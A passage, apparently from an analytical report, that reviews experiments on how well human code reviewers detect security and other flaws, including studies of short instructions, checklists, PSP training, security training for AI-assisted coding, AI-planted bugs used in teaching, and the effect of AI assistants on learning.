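| 6% (unchecked call) | 25% | 44% | 51 |
| 3% | 14% | 26% | 98 |
| 1.5% (repeated rebalancing) | 7% | 14% | 205 |

Adding reviewers is practical for flaws that nearly half of reviewers would catch. For harder flaws, a team would need more reviewers than most companies have developers. Raising the detection rate, *p*, helps much more. If training raised it from 3% to 46%, the team would need 5 reviewers instead of 98.

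The same formula applies to false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 10% of sound changes, at least one of five will object to 41% of them. In the earlier example of 1,000 changes, 20 of them flawed, five such reviewers would catch 19 of the flawed changes but also flag about 400 sound ones. About one in 22 flagged changes would be flawed, compared with one in 12 for a single reviewer. The team could require two reviewers to agree before it acts, but it would then lose some of the extra catches.

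### When the whole group has the same gap

The formula overestimates how many flaws a group of reviewers will catch if *p* is an average over flaws of very different difficulty. Suppose that each reviewer has a 90% chance of catching each flaw in the easier half and a 2% chance of catching each flaw in the harder half. The average detection rate is 46%, so by the formula five reviewers would catch 95% of flaws. They would actually catch nearly all of the easy flaws but 10% of the hard ones, or 55% overall. Even twenty reviewers would catch only 67%.

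Bug bounties are standing offers by companies to pay outsiders who report vulnerabilities. *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022) reports that 30% to 40% of bug bounty submissions are duplicates. Usually only the first person to report a flaw gets paid, so researchers rush to new programmes and look for the easier bugs first. Inviting more researchers therefore adds many more people looking for easy flaws than for hard ones.

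A worse failure occurs when reviewers have the same gap in their knowledge. If 51% of all reviewers know about a certain kind of flaw, 90% of those catch it, and nobody else does, then a reviewer picked at random from the whole profession has a 46% chance of catching it, and five picked this way have a 95% chance. But companies recruit people with similar backgrounds and send them on the same courses. In the extreme case, either everyone at a company knows about the flaw or nobody does. At 49% of companies, *p* is then zero for every reviewer, so the formula gives zero for any *n*. Averaged over all companies, a team of five or fifty reviewers catches the flaw 51% of the time.

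This could easily happen with the faulty path check in the reports example. Five colleagues who know about path traversal, but not that a prefix check can be fooled, might each try `../../etc/passwd`, see the error and approve the change. The author would take five approvals as strong evidence that the code is safe, even though all five colleagues ran the same test.

Whole professions can have gaps too, though these are harder to demonstrate. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (2026) compares about 23,800 findings from four years of public audits with real attacks. Only 4.3% of the findings concerned price manipulation and faulty oracles, the services that supply a contract with outside data such as prices, but these flaws accounted for a much larger share of the money stolen. Perhaps auditors miss them because spotting them takes some knowledge of financial markets as well as code. Or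 the flaws may be rare but unusually lucrative for thieves, so that auditors could be catching most of them and the few they miss could still account for the losses.

A team whose reviewers all have the same gap in their knowledge gains most from adding one person without that gap. If none of five reviewers knows about a type of flaw, a sixth with the same background won't help the team catch it. If one of the five learns to catch it 90% of the time, the team's chance of catching it rises from zero to 90%, and training the other four as well can add at most ten percentage points. It may therefore be better to send each reviewer on a different course.

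## Randomised tests of short instructions, warnings and checklists

Auditors know they are looking for vulnerabilities, while ordinary reviewers may be focused on other things. To find out how much this matters, researchers can give everyone the same flawed code, tell a randomly chosen group to look for security problems, and compare how many people in each group find the flaw. Random assignment should make the groups about equally skilled, unlike the groups in the comparisons between novices and experts.

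### A textbook flaw and an unfamiliar one

In 2021, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, in *Why Don’t Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, randomised the flaw itself. They asked 146 people, mostly software developers, to review about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' vacations. Of these, 105 had programmed professionally for at least three years. Nobody knew that the experiment was about security. For 80 of them, the change contained this SQL injection:

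```java
String query =
    "SELECT * FROM tblemployees WHERE employeeID='" + employeeID + "'";
```

The line builds a database command by joining fixed text to an employee ID that comes from the user. If the ID is 42, the command retrieves the employee with that ID. But if the user types `' or '1'='1`, the command ends in `WHERE employeeID='' or '1'='1'`. That condition is true for every employee, so the database returns all of them. Textbooks teach SQL injection with very similar examples.

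The other 66 people got a change in which that line was safe but this function was not:

```java
double calculateCostOfVacationDays(int numOfDaysToBuy, int employeeLevel) {
    return numOfDaysToBuy * getVacationPriceMultiplier(employeeLevel) * 10;
}
```

The function calculates what an employee pays for extra days off by multiplying the number of days by a seniority multiplier and then by ten. It doesn't reject negative numbers, so an employee can request −5 days. If the multiplier is 2, the cost is −100, and the company pays the employee 100.

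Both flaws arise because the program accepts whatever the user typed without checking it. Yet 52 of the 80 reviewers (65%) reported the SQL injection, and only 14 of the 66 (21%) reported the negative quantity. Braz and colleagues describe the SQL injection as seven times more likely to be found, but that figure is an odds ratio. The detection rate was about three times as high.

The result supports the idea that reviewers find flaws largely by recognising familiar patterns. People who caught the SQL injection mostly said it was common and easy to notice, or that they had seen it before. One wrote that any SQL statement made them think of injection. People who caught the negative quantity more often credited a general habit, such as checking all user input. But familiarity may not explain the whole gap, because the SQL injection is visible in a single line, while the negative quantity is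 a missing check, so there is no faulty line to notice.

Carelessness is a poor explanation for the low figure. The researchers had also planted an ordinary bug in the code, a mishandled corner case, and 56% of the people whose code had the negative quantity flaw found that bug. Most of them missed the negative quantity.

### A second look after a warning

After the first review, Braz and colleagues told everyone that the change contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and asked those who had not found it to look again. On the second look, 13 of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection found it, and 7 of the 52 who had missed the negative quantity found that.

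These counts give a rough division of reviewers into those who found the flaw unaided, those who missed it through lack of attention, and those who missed it through lack of knowledge. For the SQL injection, 65% found it unaided, 16% (13 of 80) found it once warned, and 19% (15 of 80) never found it. For the negative quantity, the shares were 21%, 11% and 68%. Even a reminder that worked perfectly would therefore have raised detection of the negative quantity only to 32%. (In their text, Braz and colleagues put detection of this flaw at 18% before the warning and 40% in all, but their own counts give 21% and 32%.)

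The share of attention failures is probably overestimated, because the warning came with a second look at the code. Nobody got a second look without a warning, so it is unclear how many people would have found the flaw just by rereading the change. Three explanations from people who reported the SQL injection only on the second look were that they had noticed it the first time but weren't confident enough to mention it. Neither a reminder to look nor a course in recognising SQL injection would directly fix that failure to report.

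The share of knowledge failures is probably too high as well. When people who never found the negative quantity explained why, they mentioned a lack of attention ten times and a lack of knowledge or experience only six times. Another eight mentions came from people who mistook the ordinary bug for the vulnerability. Some of them may never have searched for another flaw, because anyone who believed they had already found the vulnerability could skip the second look. Braz and colleagues suggest that this mistake is itself a sign of missing security knowledge, which is plausible, but 68% is still best read as an upper limit.

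### One instruction before the review

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) avoided the problem of the second look by giving the instruction to randomly chosen participants before the review and having everyone review the code only once. The 150 participants read 160 lines of Java that registered new users of a website. The researchers told all of them to assume that the code compiled and passed its tests, so any remaining faults would be ones the tests had missed.

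The code contained two password vulnerabilities. Websites usually store a password only as a hash, a scrambled version that is hard to turn back into the original. Whenever the database failed to save a new user, the program wrote the whole failed command, including the user's email address and password hash, to a log file. Anyone who could read the log could try to work out the password. The other vulnerability was the program's use of MD5, an old hash function. MD5 runs very fast, so an attacker who has stolen the hashes can test enormous numbers of guesses.

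One group received no further instructions. Another learned that the researchers were interested in security issues and read a definition of a vulnerability. Two more groups received the same instruction plus a checklist, and the researchers asked them to work through every item. The general checklist had 22 questions, cut down from a 78-item list published by OWASP, a web security foundation. The tailored checklist had seven questions, all relevant to this change. Both checklists included items that pointed towards the two vulnerabilities.

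| Group | People | Found the logged password data | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No security instruction | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Security instruction | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Instruction and general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Instruction and tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Braz and colleagues print the last figure as 61%, but 28 of 41 is 68%.

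An instruction that takes less than a minute to read raised detection far more than any difference in years of work did in the comparisons of novices and professionals. Without an instruction, the detection rate for the logged password data was 3%, but this figure is very uncertain because it rests on one person out of 33. The true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 16%. Even at 16%, the instruction would have nearly tripled detection.

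Braz and colleagues report that instructed developers were eight times more likely to detect a vulnerability, but this is another odds ratio. The 33 reviewers without the instruction each had two flaws to find, and together they found 8 of a possible 66, or 12%. The three instructed groups found 127 of a possible 234, or 54%. The detection rate was about 4.5 times as high, and the odds ratio is 8.6. At least one of the two flaws was found by 24% of the uninstructed reviewers and 72% of the instructed ones, a threefold rise and an odds ratio of 8.0.

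### The same miss rate with different causes

The instruction was assigned at random, so the difference between the first two groups estimates how many people miss each flaw only because they aren't looking for it. The next table compares these estimates with those from the 2021 experiment.

| Flaw | Found without a prompt | Found only with a prompt | Missed even with a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
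| SQL injection | 65% | 16% | 19% |
| Negative quantity | 21% | 11% | 68% |
| Use of MD5 | 21% | 40% | 39% |
| Logged password data | 3% | 43% | 54% |

Without a prompt, reviewers caught the negative quantity and the use of MD5 equally often, at 21%. A prompt brought the total to 32% for the negative quantity and 61% for MD5. A team therefore cannot tell from the unprompted rate alone how much a reminder would help. The gap between the two prompted rates is wide, although the comparison is not exact because one prompt came after a first review and the other before it.

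The last column also mixes different causes. People who had the instruction alone and still missed MD5 gave a lack of knowledge or experience as a reason seven times, which makes sense because nothing in the code shows that MD5 is weak. Those who missed the logged password data said six times that they had overlooked it and four times that they lacked knowledge or experience. Many programmers would see the danger of logging password data once they noticed it, so practice in tracing where sensitive data goes might help them more than learning more security facts.

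### Which reviewers found the flaws

In both experiments, the researchers also asked participants about their background and habits, then used logistic regression to see which answers predicted whether a participant caught the flaw. Years of professional experience did not predict this in either experiment, which is consistent with the weak results for years of work elsewhere.

The most consistent predictor of detection was whether people said they actively thought about vulnerabilities when writing code. It predicted detection in 2021, and in 2022 it predicted who found the logged password data, but not who found MD5. Someone with this habit may not need an instruction to look. But in the 2022 experiment, people described their habits after the researchers had shown them both flaws, so those who had found the flaws may have been more likely to say that they always think about security.

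In 2021, people who reviewed code more often were more likely to detect flaws. Each step up the frequency scale, for example from weekly to daily, was associated with about 2.6 times the odds of detection. In 2022, review frequency did not predict detection. This may be because most participants in that experiment were instructed to look for security problems, which could have made up for a lack of regular practice, or the earlier result may have been due to chance.

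The researchers also asked whether people had ever taken a security course, which is the closest these experiments came to measuring domain training. Among the 80 reviewers of the SQL injection in 2021, those who had taken a course were more likely to find it (p = 0.03). When the researchers adjusted for other traits and included both flaws, the odds ratio for courses was 1.3, with a margin of error from about 0.4 to 4, so courses could do nothing or help a great deal. The yes-or-no question also doesn't distinguish a one-hour video from a university degree in security.

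### Freelancers and password storage

A smaller experiment with other reviewers found an effect in the same direction. Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues (2021), in *Code Reviewing as Methodology for Online Security Studies with Developers*, asked freelance developers to review password-storage code and prompted half of them to consider security. *Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers* (Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith, 2022) reports that each of the 44 freelancers saw one insecure piece of code. Prompting significantly increased their awareness of security. Nearly half the freelancers wanted to release the insecure code, although they had said they felt responsible for security.

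A security prompt also helps people writing code. *Replication* (Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues, 2020) found that 15 of 22 freelancers (68%) stored passwords securely when the task description asked for it, compared with 5 of 21 (24%) when it didn't. Writing and reviewing are different tasks, but the similar results make it less likely that the effect depends on one research team's choice of code.

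People might also behave differently because they know they are in an experiment. The same research group had tested this by hiring freelancers through an invented company, so the freelancers thought it was an ordinary job. Naiakshina and colleagues report that openly recruited freelancers later behaved much the same. In another of the group's experiments, company developers chose more secure methods than freelancers or students, but they too did better with a prompt. These comparisons all involved writing code to store passwords, so they offer only indirect reassurance about experiments on code review.

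An instruction can also draw attention away from security. In *Write, Read, or Fix?*, Fulton, Lewis and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 112 Python programmers to write encryption code, read existing code and comment on its problems, or fix existing code. The code for readers and fixers contained five vulnerabilities, none of which made the accompanying tests fail. One was a value that should have been random for every encrypted message but was always the same. The fixers could run the tests, and many concentrated on getting the code to run and pass them. They identified a much narrower range of vulnerabilities than the readers, even though their task included fixing any vulnerabilities they found. Reviewers of AI-written code who spend their time getting the tests to pass may miss subtle flaws in the same way.

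### When a checklist helps

The 2022 experiment tested only how much a checklist adds to a security instruction, because everyone who had a checklist had also received the instruction. It therefore does not show whether a checklist alone would help. The added benefit could still be moderate. Detection of MD5 was 7 percentage points higher with the tailored list than with the instruction alone, with a margin of error of about 21 points either way.

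The participants' comments suggest why the lists added so little. A list can remind people to look, but the instruction had already done that. Of the 76 people with a checklist, 32 said it had helped them. Some went back to a line they had skimmed, and one said the list reminded them of the problem with MD5. A few didn't know how strong MD5 is, and the list led them to look it up on the web. Others assumed they knew, including one person who had judged MD5 "a good choice".

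A checklist question such as "Is the hash function strong?" works for reviewers who know that MD5 is weak or are unsure enough to look it up. A reviewer who believes that MD5 is strong will tick "yes". An item such as "Reject MD5" would give that reviewer the missing fact, but the list would then need a separate item for every possible bad choice. OWASP's full list already has 78 items, and reviewers are less likely to read a long list.

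Braz and colleagues report that experiments with students have given mixed but often better results. Rong and colleagues found that checklists helped to guide students through reviews. In Oladele and Adedayo's experiment, undergraduates with a checklist found more faults and had 50% fewer false positives than those who read the code without any method. Akinola and Osofisan also compared a checklist with no method, and found no significant difference. Part of a checklist's benefit may therefore come from giving novices something definite to look for, which a single sentence might do almost as well.

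Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues (2022), in *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?*, tested whether professionals with little review experience need more help than a checklist. They hired developers from an Indian outsourcing company and analysed results from 67 of them, most of whom did not regularly review code. The developers looked for ordinary defects in the same three changes to a text editor that Baum and colleagues had used. One group had no help, and another had an 18-item checklist beside the code. A third had a guided checklist, which took them through the change one class or method at a time, highlighted the relevant code, and made them tick each item before going on.

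| Change | No list (29 people) | Checklist (23) | Guided checklist (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 3 defects | 7% | 14% | 20% |
| Large A, 9 defects | 9% | 7% | 6% |
| Large B, 10 defects | 1% | 4% | 2% |

The guided checklist looks best on the small change and the ordinary checklist on one of the large changes, but neither result is firm. A difference of 13 percentage points on the small change is about 0.4 defects per person. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues ran 16 such comparisons and found two significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about one. People using the guided checklist also took longer, averaging 82 minutes for the three reviews, compared with 51 minutes for people without a checklist.

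Wurzel Gonçalves suggested to the magazine Horizons that a guided checklist does not help on complex changes because it restricts how people approach the code. This fits *Code Review Comprehension* (2025), in which skilled reviewers adapted their approach to the change instead of following a fixed sequence. It is less clear that beginners would do better choosing their own approach. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024) concludes from earlier research that checklists help with complex reviews and may get in the way on simpler ones. This experiment only partly fits that pattern. The ordinary checklist did look helpful on one of the two large changes, but the guided checklist looked most helpful on the small change.

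The two groups who reviewed these changes differed from each other by much more than any effect of the lists. Without a checklist, Baum and colleagues' reviewers found 59% of the defects in the small change and 35% in each of the large ones. The outsourcing company's developers found 12.5%, 7.5% and 2.4% on average, with or without one. Practice in reviewing may explain part of this gap, but so may motivation and tiredness. Baum and colleagues' reviewers included only those who chose to finish a long experiment. The outsourcing company's project manager picked its participants, 39 of whom had already worked more than eight hours that day, and 30 said they were moderately or very stressed.

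A checklist should therefore help most when a reviewer would not think to check something but can judge it once reminded. Many novices overlook ordinary faults, such as a loop that ends too early, but can recognise them when prompted. This is less often true of specialised flaws, because a reminder to check the hash function is of little use to a reviewer who does not know which functions are weak.

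### The same instruction every day

In all of these experiments, researchers gave participants the instruction or warning once, shortly before they read the code. A team would have to repeat it for every change, and none of the researchers tested whether it would still work after a month.

The effect may fade in daily work. In the experiments, every change contained a vulnerability, so anyone who followed the instruction had something to find. A reviewer at work might check fifty changes in a row, find no vulnerabilities, and have little reason to look hard at the next one. Fatigue may also weaken the effect. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) cites earlier research in which decision fatigue, which includes inattention and impulsiveness, made reviews slower and less effective. Warnings that an AI tool attaches to every suggestion could lose their effect in the same way.

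A general expectation that developers ensure security seems to influence reviewers less than an instruction given just before a review. In the survey by Braz and Bacchelli, 126 of the 182 respondents worked for companies or projects that expected developers to ensure security, including through code review. Yet only 9 mentioned security when asked which issues they look for. Two-thirds of respondents also said nobody acknowledged them for reviewing code securely. An employer's policy may be too remote to affect what a reviewer thinks about while reading a particular change.

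On the other hand, security auditors look for vulnerabilities all day and keep finding them. If the instruction works by giving people a definite job, and not only by surprising them, it could keep working as long as the job stays definite. A team could ask one reviewer of each change to look only for security problems and rotate this duty, or give the instruction only for changes that handle passwords, payments or text from users. The reviewer would then find something more often and see the instruction less often. No trial has tested either arrangement, but a team could run one by choosing at random which changes carry the instruction and counting the confirmed vulnerabilities in each group.

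If a team asks all its reviewers to concentrate on security, they may also report fewer ordinary bugs. In the 2021 experiment, 70 people missed the ordinary bug in their first review, and none of them reported it later. Some did no second review because they had already found the vulnerability. The others had just heard that the change contained a vulnerability, so they had no particular reason to look for or mention anything else.

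### The cost in false alarms

An instruction to look for security problems could also make reviewers object to sound code more often. The experiments by Braz and colleagues cannot show how often this happens, because every change the reviewers saw contained a vulnerability.

General suspicion probably doesn't fully explain the rise in detection, because a comment counted as a catch only if it identified the actual flaw. Writing "this looks unsafe" at the top of the file would not have counted. But reviewers who comment on twice as many lines will flag the flawed one more often, even if their judgement has not improved.

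How much this matters depends on whether false alarms rise faster than catches. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 changes are flawed, that uninstructed reviewers wrongly object to 5% of the sound ones, and that an instruction raises the detection rate from 12% to 54%, as it did on average for the two password flaws. Without the instruction, reviewers will catch about 2 flawed changes and raise 49 false alarms, so about one objection in 21 is correct. If the instruction raises the false alarm rate by the same factor of 4.5, to 22.5%, they will catch about 11 flawed changes and raise about 220 false alarms. The share of correct objections is unchanged, but each additional catch comes with about 20 additional false alarms.

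If false alarms rise only to 10%, there will be 98 of them, and about one objection in ten will be correct. Each additional catch then brings about 6 more false alarms. That is worthwhile if a missed vulnerability could expose every user's password and a false alarm takes ten minutes to settle, but not if each false alarm delays a release by a day. An instruction could therefore be worth giving for code that stores passwords and a waste of time for code that sets the colour of a button, even if it raised detection equally in both.

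## Before-and-after studies of training that lasts hours or weeks

A short instruction helps reviewers who could already recognise a flaw. The rest have to learn how first, and researchers often study such learning by testing the same people before and after a course. Each person is compared with themselves, so differences in talent between groups don't matter. But people also change between the two tests for other reasons, such as getting used to the task. To rule this out, researchers need a second group that does the same tasks without the training.

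### A course in catching one's own mistakes

Thousands of engineers have taken courses in the Personal Software Process (PSP), a working method for individuals that Watts Humphrey developed. They write a series of small programs, ten in the original course and eight or seven in later versions, and log every defect, including when they made and removed it. At first they only keep this log, then they also learn to estimate a program's size and how long it will take. In the eight-program version, they start reviewing their own designs and code at the fifth program, using checklists tailored to each engineer and templates for detailed design. They do these reviews before compiling, which exposes errors such as a missing bracket.

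The main measure of these reviews is the yield, which Grazioli, Nichols and Vallespir, in *An Analysis of Student Performance during the Introduction of the PSP*, define as

yield = 100 × defects removed before compiling ÷ defects made before compiling

An engineer who makes 20 defects before compiling and removes 9 of them in time has a yield of 45%.

Yield rises during the course, but estimates of the increase vary a lot. Hayes and Over analysed the original course in 1997 and reported a median increase of 50%, according to *Improving Software Developer's Competence* (2013). The 2013 paper itself found a 3.5-fold increase among 58 students, but their results varied so much that the increase was not statistically significant. Grazioli, Nichols and Vallespir started from the records of 347 engineers on the two later versions of the course and found that yield rose by a factor of 1.9 on average.

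The timing of the increase matters more than its exact size for judging the value of training. Yield did not change significantly while engineers were only logging defects and learning to estimate. It jumped at the first program where they reviewed their work, and Grazioli, Nichols and Vallespir found no significant change between programs that used the same techniques. Before the jump, the course had no separate step for finding defects before compiling, so the increase is mostly the difference between people who look for defects and people who were not asked to. If the engineers had also been getting better at recognising defects, yield should have kept rising with each later review, but a slow rise could have gone unnoticed because they wrote only a few more programs after the first review.

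Reviews were still worth the effort. *The Personal Software Process, Experiences from Denmark* (2019) reports that on a 2001 course at Copenhagen Business School, design and code reviews took about 10% of the engineers' effort, removed almost a third of all defects and halved the time needed for testing. The full Personal Software Process (PSP) takes more effort. Prechelt and Unger (1999) note in *A controlled experiment on the effects of PSP training* that its proponents say it does not reduce productivity, but Grazioli, Nichols and Vallespir found that engineers ended up writing code at about 0.7 times their earlier speed. The three researchers attribute this to the extra design documents and record-keeping. *Quality Is Free* (2016), which also uses PSP course data, concludes that personal reviews alone bring no net increase in cost.

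### What the logs leave out

An engineer can log only the defects that somebody finds. Suppose an engineer's code has 20 defects, of which 9 are removed in review, 6 are found by compiling and testing, and 5 are never found. The log shows 15 defects and a yield of 60%, but the true yield is 45%. The 5 hidden defects are the subtle flaws, since they passed every test. Missing a subtle flaw therefore doesn't lower a reviewer's measured yield, and a reviewer who catches every missing bracket but no subtle flaws can score 100%.

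Logging habits can change the figure too. If the same engineer starts to log five small typing errors they used to fix without recording, the log will show 14 of 20 defects removed before compiling, or 70%, even though the program is no better. And PSP engineers review code they have just written, so they know what it is supposed to do but may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the flaw. Neither applies to someone reviewing a colleague's or a model's code.

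The improvement could also come from practice, because all the programs on the course are similar. Grazioli, Vallespir and colleagues tested this in *The Impact of the PSP on Software Quality*. They had 22 advanced students in Uruguay write the same eight programs over a semester with only the log, without reviews or design templates, and compared them with 40 engineers who had taken the full course. The table shows the median number of defects per thousand lines that each group found by compiling and by testing.

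| Group and stage | Programs 1–2 | Programs 3–4 | Programs 5–8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full course, compiling | 26.7 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Log only, compiling | 56.6 | 39.7 | 37.8 |
| Full course, testing | 18.8 | 9.9 | 5.4 |
| Log only, testing | 39.1 | 16.5 | 19.8 |

Using only the log, the students cut the defects they found in testing by more than half between the first two programs and the next two. If they had heard a lecture on software quality in between, a before-and-after study could have wrongly credited the lecture. After those four programs, the students stopped improving, and their test results got slightly worse. The engineers on the full course kept improving once they began to review their work. The reviews and design techniques probably accounted for these later gains, although people were not assigned to the two groups at random, and most PSP courses train professionals rather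 than students.

The engineers did not make fewer defects once they started reviewing. The average total was 29.9 per thousand lines in programs 3 and 4 and 35.6 in programs 5 to 8, a difference that was not statistically significant. Subtracting the defects found by compiling and testing shows that those found at other stages rose from 2.3 per thousand lines (8% of the total) to 24.1 (68%). This increase is much larger than the factor of 1.9, even though both analyses drew on courses from the same years. The PSP data clearly show that people find many of their own defects when they set aside time to look, but they don't give a stable figure for how many more people find than they otherwise would.

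### Twelve developers before and after security training

The PSP teaches engineers to look for defects in general rather than those of a particular domain. *A Quasi-Experimental Developer Study of Security Training in LLM-Assisted Web Application Development* (Kharma, Sabbah and colleagues, 2026) tested domain training with 12 developers who wrote code with an AI model. Half had more than five years of professional experience. Each developer twice built part of a user-account system, with features such as login, password reset and document handling. Everyone used the same version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 through the same web page. The written requirements listed what the system should do but did not prescribe any security measures.

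Between the two sessions, the developers received training that covered common security weaknesses and taught them to ask where each one should be fixed, for instance in the framework's settings or in the application's own rules. It also included a prompt template in which they were to state who may access what, how the program should check its inputs and what security assumptions they were making. Kharma and colleagues logged when each person's training started and ended but don't report how long it took.

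Two of the researchers then examined all 24 programs by hand. They confirmed 162 weaknesses in the programs from before the training and 111 in those from after it, 31% fewer. Critical weaknesses fell from 24 to 5 and high-severity ones from 80 to 54, while medium and low ones together fell only from 58 to 52. When weaknesses were scored by severity, from one point for low to four for critical, nine developers improved, two stayed the same and one got worse (p = 0.006).

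| Type of weakness | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication, passwords and account recovery | 47 | 26 |
| Authorisation (who may see or change what) | 30 | 14 |
| Logs and error messages that reveal too much | 28 | 20 |
| Secrets, sensitive data and cryptography | 16 | 15 |
| Protection against overload and repeated guessing | 13 | 15 |
| Configuration and debugging features | 12 | 8 |
| Sessions and browser requests | 8 | 8 |
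| Input validation and unsafe connections | 6 | 4 |
| File handling | 2 | 1 |

The top two rows account for 37 of the overall drop of 51 weaknesses. The training had emphasised both topics, and a developer can fix many such weaknesses by adding a sentence to the prompt, such as "users may open only their own documents". The number of cryptography weaknesses hardly changed. Kharma and colleagues suggest that cryptography depends more on the framework's default settings and on deeper expertise that a prompt template can't supply. This fits the experiments with short instructions, where many reviewers still missed the use of MD5. But several of these counts are so small that one or two developers could have changed them.

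### What else could explain the improvement

No group in this experiment did both sessions without the training. Kharma and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have helped, but consider it unlikely to explain all of the improvement, partly because half the developers started with one set of tasks and half with the other, and because everyone began the second session with a clean copy of the project. Those precautions rule out an easier second task or leftover code as the cause, but they don't rule out practice. By the second session, all 12 developers had already built one such system with the same model, and the Uruguayan students improved considerably after only two programs.

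The training also told developers that security mattered, which the requirements had not. That alone can have a large effect, as it did when Danilova and colleagues asked freelancers to store passwords securely. Some of the 19 critical weaknesses that disappeared may therefore have come from inattention to security, which a one-sentence instruction would have corrected without any training. A third group given only that instruction would have shown how much the rest of the training added.

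The reviewers co-wrote the paper, and it doesn't mention any step to hide from them which programs were written after the training. They followed a written guide and judged each program independently before comparing notes. This limits bias, but whether a weakness is rated critical or high depends partly on judgement, and the largest change was in critical weaknesses.

The junior developers seemed to improve more than the seniors. Their programs averaged 14.3 weaknesses before the training and 8.2 after, while the seniors' average fell from 12.7 to 10.3. The seniors' entire decrease came from one developer, who went from 17 weaknesses to 2. The other five had a total of 59 weaknesses before the training and 60 after, although their critical ones fell from 8 to 1. With six people in each group, the difference between juniors and seniors was not statistically significant.

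Most importantly for code review, Kharma and colleagues measured the code that developers produced with the model, not the flaws they caught in it. A developer could have written a better prompt and received safer code without reading it. Someone who knows to ask for a check on who owns a document is probably more likely to notice when that check is missing, but they would have to notice it in code that looks complete, without anyone asking about ownership.

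### Practice on AI code with planted bugs

Reviewers could instead practise on the kind of code they will have to check. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI assistant that deliberately made mistakes, which students used in an introductory C programming course at the University of Auckland. The students described a task in words, such as counting the negative numbers in a list, and the assistant wrote a program. If the program passed hidden tests, the system had the model write five slightly faulty versions and showed the student the first one that compiled but failed a test. If the original program was already wrong, the student saw it unchanged.

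The planted bugs were small. In one, a loop started one place beyond the end of a list. In another, the program swapped rows and columns when marking a table. Students had a week for the assignment and needed to solve two of the five tasks for credit, and 98% of the 917 who took part did so.

The table shows what happened after a student's first faulty program for a task.

| | Planted bug | Model's own mistake |
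|---|---|---|
| Student edited the code first | 68% | 45% |
| Those edits led to a working program | 92% | 63% |
| Median size of the edit, in characters | 4 | 24 |

The planted bugs were easier to repair because the system added them only to correct programs. The model's own mistakes often came from a vague or incomplete prompt, so students more often rewrote the prompt instead of repairing the code. Pădurean and colleagues therefore don't treat the figures as a fair comparison of difficulty.

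A failed test had already shown the students that the program was wrong, so the 92% is not a detection rate. The course had also warned them that the assistant was likely to make mistakes. They only had to find and fix the fault, and they could run the tests again after each attempt. A reviewer facing a subtle flaw has no failed test and does not know whether there is anything to find. The students also saw almost no correct programs, so the exercise gave them little practice in approving sound code.

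Many students named code understanding and debugging as benefits, and one compared spotting errors to training on chess puzzles. But students can find an exercise useful without getting better at other tasks, and Pădurean and colleagues did not test them on new code before or afterwards, which they name as a next step. To practise review, students could be given a mix of correct programs and programs with a planted bug that the visible tests miss, decide which to approve, and only then learn the answers. In some of the programs, the bug should be that a necessary check is missing. The examples that Pădurean and colleagues print all change code that the reader can see, unlike the missing check on vacation days that most reviewers overlooked.

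### Learning a subject while an assistant writes the code

Reviewers learn much of what they know by writing and debugging code, so they may learn less if an assistant does that work. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 programmers who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. A randomly chosen half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write complete solutions. All the programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was to print a message every second while other parts of the program kept running. They then took a 14-question quiz on Trio without AI.

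Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports that the group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67% (p = 0.01). The paper also reports a difference of 17%, but its reported gap of 4.15 points out of 27 is closer to 15 percentage points. The group with the assistant was not significantly faster. Programmers without the assistant scored higher on average at every level of experience, so the result does not seem to depend on a few beginners.

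The gap was largest on the debugging questions, which asked people to identify and explain errors, and smallest on questions about what code does. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, so it is less certain than the overall result. Their explanation is that both groups read plenty of code, but those without the assistant ran into more errors and had to solve them alone. A reviewer with this mix of skills could follow a change line by line and still be poor at seeing what is wrong with it.

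Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted most of the people with the assistant by how they had used it.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it repeatedly debug or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
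| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The people who asked the assistant only about concepts scored about as well as the group without it. Those who used it to find and fix errors, the part of the work closest to review, scored lowest. These groups are very small. People also chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may have been more eager to learn, and telling everyone to ask for explanations might not raise their scores to 65%.

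The experiment measured learning over about half an hour, with a chat assistant that people had to ask for help. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with coding agents, which need less detailed requests. If they are right, a year of work with AI will add less to a reviewer's knowledge than a year of work did before, and reviewers will need more formal training. The quiz covered only a library that was new to everyone, so it did not test whether experienced people lose knowledge they already have.

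### Length of training and forgetting

None of these researchers assigned people to shorter and longer versions of the same training and compared the results.

| Training | Length | Comparison group | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSP course | 7 to 10 programs | Students with the log only, not randomised | Defects that engineers logged in their own code |
| Security and prompting package | Logged but not reported | None | Weaknesses in code written with AI |
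| AI code with planted bugs | Up to five tasks within a week | None | Repairs after a failed test |
| Learning Trio with or without AI | Up to 35 minutes | Randomised | Quiz that included debugging |

Grazioli, Nichols and Vallespir compared the seven-program and eight-program PSP courses only to separate the effect of the techniques from that of practice. They left out the eighth program, so the comparison doesn't measure the value of an extra program. Shen and Tamkin gave both groups the same time limit and varied only how they learned. Their result suggests that hours are a poor measure of training, because people learned very different amounts in 35 minutes.

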